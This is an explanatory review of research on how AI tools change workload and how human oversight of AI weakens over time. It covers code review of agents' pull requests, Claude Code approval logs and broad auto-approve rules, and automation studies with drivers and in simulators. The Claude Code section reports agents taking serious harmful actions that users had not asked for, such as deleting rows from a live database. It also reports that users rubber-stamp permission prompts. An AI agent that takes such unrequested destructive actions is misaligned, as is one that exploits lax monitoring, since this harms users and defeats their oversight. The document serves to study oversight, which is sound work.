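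In the Gallup sample, the share of workers who used AI frequently rose from 12% in 2024 to 27% in early 2026. Even if none of the earlier users had stopped, more than half of the frequent users in 2026 had started using it frequently within the previous two years. Some of their higher engagement may therefore be due to novelty.

Chadi and Hetschko (2014) found a clear relationship between fixed-term contracts and job satisfaction only after they accounted for who was new in a job. The satisfaction of Makridis's job changers may also have been in a honeymoon period, or in the decline that follows one, for reasons unrelated to AI. His main equation has no separate term for being new in a job.

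After the early rise in satisfaction that follows a job change, known as the honeymoon, satisfaction may not always return to its previous level. In British panel data for 1991 to 2008, people who changed employers but kept their occupation got used to the change. Those who also changed occupation had a stronger honeymoon, followed by a decline in satisfaction with the work itself that lasted at least six years. An engineer who has gone from writing code to reviewing it has kept her employer and job title, but her daily work may have changed in a way closer to that of people who switched occupations.

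No published study seems to have tracked workers' feelings before and after the date each began to use AI, as Clark and colleagues did for unemployment. The Gallup panel may include enough people for such a study. Makridis counts 46,067 pairs of consecutive answers, and in 13.5% of them, about 6,200, a worker went from hardly ever using AI to using it at least a few times a year. But the average worker answered the questions about AI only 2.4 times, and such a study needs several answers on each side of the change.

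## Workplace studies of output and workload

Researchers have watched people work and counted what they produce at companies whose staff use AI heavily. In each case, people who could work faster mostly did more work. Finding out whether work has grown requires observation or counts of output, because surveys record how people feel about their work.

### A company where nobody had to use AI

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley's business school studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels, and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. They asked interviewees what they now attempted that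 they wouldn't have tried before. They reported their early results in a Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. This made more work for the engineers, who corrected their colleagues' AI-generated code, finished half-complete pull requests and coached people who were "vibe-coding" (describing a program to an AI and relying on the code it writes). Much of this help happened in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of formal code reviews would not include it.

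The working day grew longer bit by bit as people sent prompts at lunch, in meetings, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. People also worked on more tasks at once, for example by running several agents in parallel, and had to keep switching between them to check the results.

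In an interview with Laura Counts of the business school, Ye said she was most surprised that people talked about momentum and new abilities when describing a session with the AI, but about being busier and more stretched when describing their work as a whole.

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which faster work raises expectations, and people then rely more on AI to meet them. Suppose a product manager uses AI to build a small internal tool in an afternoon instead of waiting two weeks for an engineer. She enjoys it and builds three more that month. Colleagues start bringing her requests, and her manager plans the next project assuming that such tools take a day. Another product manager now looks slow and starts using AI this way too, while an engineer spends his Friday afternoons fixing what both of them have built. Nobody told the first product manager to do more, but she would now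 seem to be doing less if she went back to her old job description.

Ye writes that extra effort "becomes standard performance". The people involved may not notice, because their own reference points have moved too.

The evidence for this cycle comes from one company with no comparison group, so competition or a shortage of staff might also explain the faster pace. People's accounts of their workload before AI depend partly on memory. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress, and they warn that burnout, worse decisions and staff turnover could follow, but they did not measure those outcomes. Eight months is also too short to show whether the faster pace would level off, keep rising or fade once the novelty had gone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recognised the pattern in his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting, but he is not a typical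 employee.

### A company that ordered double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used AI.

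The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The order seems to have had little direct effect, because output rose by only about 10% when it was announced. Each developer's output rose by about another 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising with use.

To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Estimates of the average gain since adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest could be due to chance. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how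 much to use them, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Longer hours explain little of the increase. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests per active day rose much more, from 1.4 to 2.5. This fits Ranganathan and Ye's account of a denser day better than that of a longer one. But pull request counts don't measure how hard the day felt, especially since the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by the end.

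The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The number of authors had grown by about the same factor as the number of reviewers, so the extra load came from each author producing more. The target also gave developers no reason to help with reviews, because reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to their own count.

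The company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of its code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and the remaining human reviews became thinner. Pull requests that got a written comment from a person stayed slow. Before the surge, one in ten of them took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. So the overall queue got shorter because more code bypassed careful review.

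The quality measures changed much less. *Reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. At those rates, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to between six and seven, and somebody may have spent time reviewing them. The revert rate reflects only faults that someone notices and undoes, so it would miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

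This company was close to an ideal place to try AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so other companies will probably gain less. But reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who had adopted AI to help with reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews.

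### Twice the code and a little more software

He and colleagues had no records of what the company released to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

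Developers who had adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 2.8 times as many *commits* (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four marketplaces for apps and other software, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The GitHub data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and a single release may now contain more than it used to.

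Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, since people still have to review, combine and launch code after it is written. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero each would be useless without the other.

A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let *C* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort at the later stages, and *Y* the finished software, with both inputs equally important:

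*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25.

| Code | Human effort | Finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

In the model, doubling the code yields only 21% more software if people put in the same effort, and no amount of code would yield more than about 26% more. Employers might also press reviewers to work harder, because each reviewer's time becomes more valuable to them even if her pay does not change. Before AI, 10% more human effort would have raised output by 4.5%. Once the amount of code has doubled, the same 10% raises output by 8.7%.

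### The ratchet effect

When an employer sets next year's target from this year's output, a worker who does well now makes her own future targets harder to meet. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The classic case is the Soviet factory manager who avoided beating the plan by much, because the planners would then raise the next one.

Suppose a worker writes 20 reports in a 40-hour week. AI cuts the time per report from 2 hours to 1.6, which frees 8 hours a week. She spends half of that time on extra reports and keeps the other half for herself. Each year her manager sets her target at what she produced the year before.

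| Year | Weekly target | Hours needed with AI | Spare hours | Reports she writes | Hours the target would take without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 8 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 36 | 4 | 23.8 | 45 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 38 | 2 | 24.4 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 39 | 1 | 24.7 | 48.8 |

By the fourth year, she has lost seven of her eight spare hours, although her manager never asked for more than she had already shown she could do. She also depends on the tool. If her employer withdrew it and kept the target, she would need almost 49 hours a week to do a job that once took 40.

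She could avoid all this by writing exactly 20 reports and not mentioning the spare hours. The same rule can therefore raise output or produce no visible gain, depending on whether workers anticipate the next target. If output stays flat after an office adopts AI, the tool may be useless, or people may be keeping the time it saves for themselves.

Neither of the two company studies shows a complete ratchet. Ranganathan and Ye saw expectations rise without formal targets. The study by He and colleagues covered a formal target, but its data end two months before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the company made 44 pull requests a month the new starting point.

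Workers are more likely to keep the gain if their targets stay fixed, as Suh and Oh suggested about Korean workers. An employer can promise not to change a target for, say, three years, which would remove the reason to hide spare time. If the worker in the example trusted that promise, she could keep all 8 hours or trade some of them for a bonus.

What happens to the time AI saves also depends on the type of work. A payroll clerk has a fixed number of payslips to process, so she can't use the saved time to process more. Her employer may give her other tasks or cut her hours, and whether she can resist probably depends on her contract and on how easily she could find another job. Software developers rarely run out of things to build, which may be why their saved time seems to fill with more work so quickly.

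### Washing machines and cleaner shirts

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described a similar pattern in American homes in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Stoves, washing machines and other appliances made individual chores much easier, but housewives gained little free time. Standards rose. When washing became easier, for example, families expected clean clothes more often. Work also moved from other people to the housewife. The cast-iron stove spared men some of the wood-chopping but encouraged women to cook more elaborate meals. With washing machines, housewives did laundry that many families had paid someone else to do, and with cars they fetched goods that shops had once delivered.

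In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported from time-use studies that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

Some product managers in Ranganathan and Ye's study wrote code instead of asking an engineer, much as housewives with washing machines took over work from laundresses. In both cases a machine let people do a task they used to leave to others, and it soon became part of their job. Unlike laundry done at home, AI-generated code often adds to the work of colleagues, who have to check it. The extra output may also be worth less. Families benefited from cleaner clothes and better meals, but Demirer and colleagues found that the new apps brought no increase in use.

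AI's effects also look easier to reverse than those of household appliances, because a company can cut a target, hire more reviewers or restrict a tool in a single decision. Housewives had no employer, and no one person could lower the standards they had to meet. Even those standards were not permanent, since later time-diary studies found that American women's housework hours fell by almost half between the 1960s and the 1990s, among women with and without paid jobs. But families kept their washing machines, and the decline took decades.

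### Targets that companies dropped

Some companies have already stopped expecting staff to use AI as much as possible. Duolingo, the language-learning app company, announced in April 2025 that it would consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews. Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that the company dropped the plan within a year. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said employees had asked whether the company just wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He decided that people should do their jobs as well as possible, using AI where it helped.

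Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had told its staff "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026. Some employees tried to use as many *tokens* (the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill for usage) as they could, and one built a leaderboard to rank colleagues. The leaderboard came down in the spring. Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment* reports that Meta later told engineers it would not use token counts to measure their impact. Meta says it has always judged people on their contributions.

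Amazon employees seem to have felt expected to use AI even without a rule requiring it. The company told them that token use would not affect their reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that several thought managers were watching it anyway. Amazon then shut down KiroRank, an employee-built ranking, over concerns that it encouraged people to inflate their AI use. A senior vice president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, individual teams may still measure their members' AI use, so some of the pressure may remain.

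These reversals seem to have been driven more by cost and gaming than by concern about workload. A management consultant quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April and now caps each employee at $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Databricks, however, still gives its engineers an unlimited AI budget, and Omnisend, a marketing software company, offers raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding users of AI.

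The companies that did retreat dropped a target for using a tool, which is different from expecting less work. Meta's reviews now emphasise results, and in January it introduced bonuses of 200% or more for its highest performers. A Meta engineer could in principle earn one without AI, but that will be difficult if her colleagues use AI to produce twice as much. Spending caps could add to the difficulty, since an engineer whose employer limits her AI budget may still have to match the output she reached when it was unlimited.

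## Records of how people supervise deployed AI systems

At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled and human reviews became thinner. Researchers can't tell from these totals whether any one reviewer grew less careful, because the staff and the projects were changing too. For that, they need a record of the same person's decisions over months. Code-hosting sites and the companies that sell coding agents keep such records. The records cover real work and don't depend on anyone's memory or candour, but they consist of clicks, comments and timestamps, so researchers have to infer how much attention people paid.

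### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, traced 400 people who reviewed pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The projects all had at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from users.

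Yu and colleagues put the reviews in order of how many the same person had already done and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code) fell by 22%. The table compares the two ends of the range, which makes the change look large. Half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews better shows what a typical reviewer did. Approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

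The size of the agents' pull requests or reviewers' general strictness could also have changed during those months. The median size stayed flat. To check for general leniency, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. Reviewers did not become more lenient with people's code, whose approval rate fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. They approved agents' code less often than people's in January, at 30.7%, but about 10 percentage points more often by June, partly because approval of people's code had fallen.

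Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had done so far. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of reviewers, while the date had no consistent effect. This check is limited because experience and date rise together for each reviewer, and 17 reviews are hardly enough to tell their effects apart.

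### Whether the agents got better

None of these checks rules out that the agents were writing better code. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared were updated during 2025. Better code would raise approval of agents' pull requests but not people's, even if the agents' pull requests got no smaller. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that the rise in approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

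Yu and colleagues still favour habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while reviewers whose rate barely moved wrote about as many comments as before. They argue that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

However, an inline comment usually points out a problem, so even a diligent reviewer will write fewer of them about better code. Approvals and comments also depend on each other. If approvals never came with inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the first tenth's approval rate would give 1.01 comments per review, as in the table, and the last tenth's would give 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. Real approvals sometimes include comments, so the shift towards approval can't explain quite that much of the decline.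 Still, the comment counts add less evidence to the approval rates than they seem to.

The approval rate has a similar problem because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A change approved after two rounds of comments counts as one approval in three reviews, and a change approved after one round counts as one in two. Shorter exchanges would raise the approval rate even if reviewers were as strict as ever. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If agents needed fewer rounds as they improved, that could explain some of the rise in the approval rate.

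The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less time reading each change. The backlog is plausible, given what happened at He and colleagues' company, but the shorter reading time is a guess, since GitHub records when a review arrives but not how long the reviewer spent on it.

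The best argument that the reviewers themselves changed comes from people who reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. These agents come from different companies and probably would not have improved by the same amount. But this comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. Among all repeat reviewers, the rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. Devin's 3.8-point rise could be due to chance.

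Yu and colleagues could apply only one of the tests that separate habituation from trust calibration, the one about effort. The result is ambiguous because a calibrated reviewer may also spend less time on each review as defects become rarer. Researchers could apply the other tests to the same public records by checking whether a reviewer becomes stricter after somebody has to undo a change she approved, and whether approval rises as fast for code that handles passwords as for documentation.

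### Code that nobody reviewed

The 400 reviewers' records leave out every pull request that nobody looked at. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in another collection of public GitHub projects, more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for pull requests written by people. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that projects were at first willing to merge agents' code unchecked and then came to review it much as they review code written by people.

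They point out that this is the opposite of Yu and colleagues' finding. Both could be true, because one concerns how many pull requests get a review and the other what reviewers do. A project that requires somebody to look at every change might get only quick looks. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' records end in July 2025, at about the time the share of unreviewed code began to fall.

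If the trend is real, it is the clearest case in these records of a working norm returning while the AI stays in use. But the trend depends on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for pull requests by people. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Companies may also differ from open-source projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code over time.

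### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People can supervise a coding agent while it works, as well as review its pull request afterward. Most of the evidence about supervision during the work comes from Anthropic's logs of Claude Code. In late 2025 and early 2026, the period Anthropic studied, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

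Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can say no when the agent next asks for approval, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

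Answering an AI agent's prompts is only a small part of supervising it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Someone who stopped answering prompts could still do all four.

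But the logs don't establish that experienced users supervise as much as newcomers do. Anthropic's comparison counts only interruptions, and people who no longer see approval prompts can't reject them. Suppose a newcomer sees three prompts per turn, rejects 3% of them and interrupts 5% of turns. She steps in during about 13% of her turns. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns steps in less often, although her interruption rate is nearly twice as high.

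Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely people supervise it.

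The experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on Claude Code because it needed too much watching are counted among the newcomers but not among the experienced users, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who stayed. Anthropic also notes that everyone started with manual approval, so some users may just have taken time to switch to the setting they preferred.

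Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This fits the prediction of trust calibration that people step in less as an agent succeeds more. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know far more than most users about where Claude tends to fail.

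A more basic limit is that the logs don't record whether anyone was watching. If an agent runs for 40 minutes without an interruption, the log looks the same whether the user read every command or left the room. The logs also don't show how often an agent did something harmful that nobody noticed, so they can't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

The little evidence on whether people supervise more closely when more is at stake is not encouraging. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, but a complex task gives an agent more ways to go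 wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the autonomy that developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities, which seems to reflect personal habit more than the risks of each activity.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review. If developers adjusted their review to the risks they knew about, we would expect the opposite, although the heaviest users may hear about more incidents.

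Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A person can reasonably watch less closely if the agent reliably asks when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Permission prompts, plans and standing permissions

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users who see prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic suggests that many people click through reflexively. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue".

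An approval rate means little unless we know how many requests were bad. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a reviewer who rejects three at random without reading any approves 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved, or people who used to reject requests may have turned off the prompts. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence that people don't read the prompts, because most testers approved a planted dangerous command.

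Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code writes before starting work, so people who approve nearly every command have not stopped judging the agent's work altogether. It makes sense to read a plan carefully, because it arrives at a natural pause, is meant for reading, and can waste an afternoon if it is bad. Here users do seem to put more effort into checking work where a mistake would do more harm.

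However, rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for a different one, so many rejections probably reflect a preference rather than an error in the plan. Plans and commands carry different risks. A user who reads the plan carefully will make sure that the agent builds what she wants, but she may still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder, since that command may not appear in the plan.

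Many users no longer see some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command at all. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

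These rules are the strongest sign in Anthropic's records that people are not calibrating their trust. A calibrated user would let the agent reformat her code without asking but would keep the prompts for commands that can destroy something. A broad rule allows both, and she no longer sees the requests that might change her mind. Her settings would be the same whether she wrote the rule after weeks of harmless requests or in a moment of irritation. Some users may also run the agent in an isolated environment, where a broad rule carries little risk.

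Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, to look for harm. The model found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions where a person approved the actions and 2.4% of sessions where an automated check decided. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. People also chose which mode to use, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

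Anthropic supplied all of this evidence and has a stake in how people read it. In February it argued that experienced users monitor the agent actively, so rules should not require a person to approve every action. In August it argued that people approve prompts without thinking, so the automated check should be the default. These claims could be true of different users, but both support asking people for approval less often. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests, which makes the product more attractive.

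Counts of clicks and settings are simple, and Anthropic would have had little reason to exaggerate how badly its safeguard worked until it had a replacement to announce. The interpretations deserve more caution because outside researchers can't examine the sessions. For privacy reasons, even Anthropic's researchers could not read the data for the February study and relied on Claude to classify it. According to the engineering post, the automated check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August comparison is with the average user, who may not be careful.

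### Judges who went back to their old habits

People can also come to follow a machine's advice less over time. In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a compulsory part of decisions about bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Such scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using more than a million criminal cases. The law significantly changed the bail that judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released. Both effects shrank as judges returned to their previous habits.

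The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

This could be habituation, since judges saw a score in every case and responded to it less and less. It could also be calibration, because missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased along with releases, and a judge who saw people she released get into trouble might reasonably trust the scores less. But her evidence would be one-sided, since she would learn when a defendant she released did not come back but never that a defendant she jailed would have come back. A judge who learned carefully from everything she saw could therefore still end up trusting the scores too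 little.

Kentucky's judges had also kept making the decisions themselves, so they had habits to return to. The score only advised them, and ignoring it took no effort. A coding agent acts unless somebody stops it, so an overseer who makes less effort lets more of its work through. The same loss of interest in a system can therefore lead to too little or too much reliance, depending on what happens when the person does nothing.

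### Drivers on camera

Car researchers have recorded what people do while they supervise a machine. Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed on a motorway, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle the situation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks and filmed them driving it.

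*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, which studied ten drivers. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers were at first little or no more distracted with the automation than without it. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to use electronics or take their hands off the wheel as at the start.

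*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covered 19 more drivers. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which split the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their motorway driving they spent on distractions that needed their hands and eyes, such as holding a phone or eating.

| When the group drove | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
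|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (the original ten) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

With Pilot Assist on, distraction more than tripled in the two earlier groups. At first, these drivers were more careful with the automation than without it, but by the end of the month they were less careful. Distractions also lasted longer. In the group that drove between the updates, the average distraction grew from about 6 seconds to about 20. A car at the study's average speed covers more than half a kilometre in 20 seconds, though the driver may still look up during that time.

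The earlier groups' figures come from very little driving. In the footage analysed from the last two weeks, the ten original drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.0 hour, and the next ten used it for 0.6 hours. Each group was distracted for roughly ten minutes of that time, and the increase in the original group could be due to chance.

The same small numbers make calibration an unlikely explanation. The analysed footage from the first two weeks contains only about 10 to 14 minutes of Pilot Assist per driver in these groups. Drivers had used the system for longer than that, because the researchers excluded night-time and other unclear video, but probably not for long enough to learn how often it fails. When a missed failure can kill someone, a calibrated driver should take a very long time to stop watching.

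The drivers who came after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, so their attention had little room to decline. The updated system kept steering in places where the older one had stopped, which may have made it seem more capable. The researchers had also emphasised the system's benefits when training this group, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The group had only nine people, so a few habitual phone users could account for much of the figure. An analysis that looked only for change over time would have missed the problem in this group, even though it was the most distracted.

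In an IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, which Electronics360 summarises, drivers learned to satisfy the system's attention reminders before the warnings escalated, and many then used this skill to do other things. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. The car would have recorded a prompt response to each reminder, much as Claude Code records an approval, and only the camera showed what the driver was doing between reminders.

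## Controlled experiments on attention and approval

In an experiment, researchers can plant a machine's failures, so they know what each person watching it should have caught. They can also give people different machines to watch and compare the results. The researchers who put cameras in cars could see where drivers looked, but they couldn't make a car fail on cue to see whether the driver would notice.

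### A machine that is always equally reliable

The classic experiment used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to steer a target with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level and watch four dials for faults. An automatic system detected most of the faults. The dials went wrong 16 times in every ten-minute block. If the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the system fixed it within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to spot the fault and press a key. Faults that both the system and the person missed went away after ten seconds.

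Some participants worked with a system whose reliability never changed. For half of them, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). The remaining participants had a system that alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Until the last 20 minutes, both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 faults per block left to catch.

The two groups started at about the same level. From the second block onwards, people with the varying system caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. People with the constant system kept missing far more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported this experiment and another, with 40 participants in all, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They found that the gap began at about 20 minutes.

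Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely participants watched the dials between those whose system missed 7 faults in every block and those whose system missed 2. This suggests that people were not simply adjusting their effort to how good the system was, though the groups were small and the study may have missed a modest difference. The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, a system that changed every ten minutes kept the view from hardening.

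Lack of skill wasn't the problem either, because both groups had caught most faults in practice, when they did everything by hand. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the automatic system stopped catching faults without warning, and its green light stayed on throughout. The constant group improved but still did worse than the varying group, even though it had done the same job well in practice.

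In the other experiment, watching the dials was the only task, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught faults very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In this simulator, people became complacent only when something else needed their attention. The instructions in the original experiment also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so this doesn't explain the gap between them.

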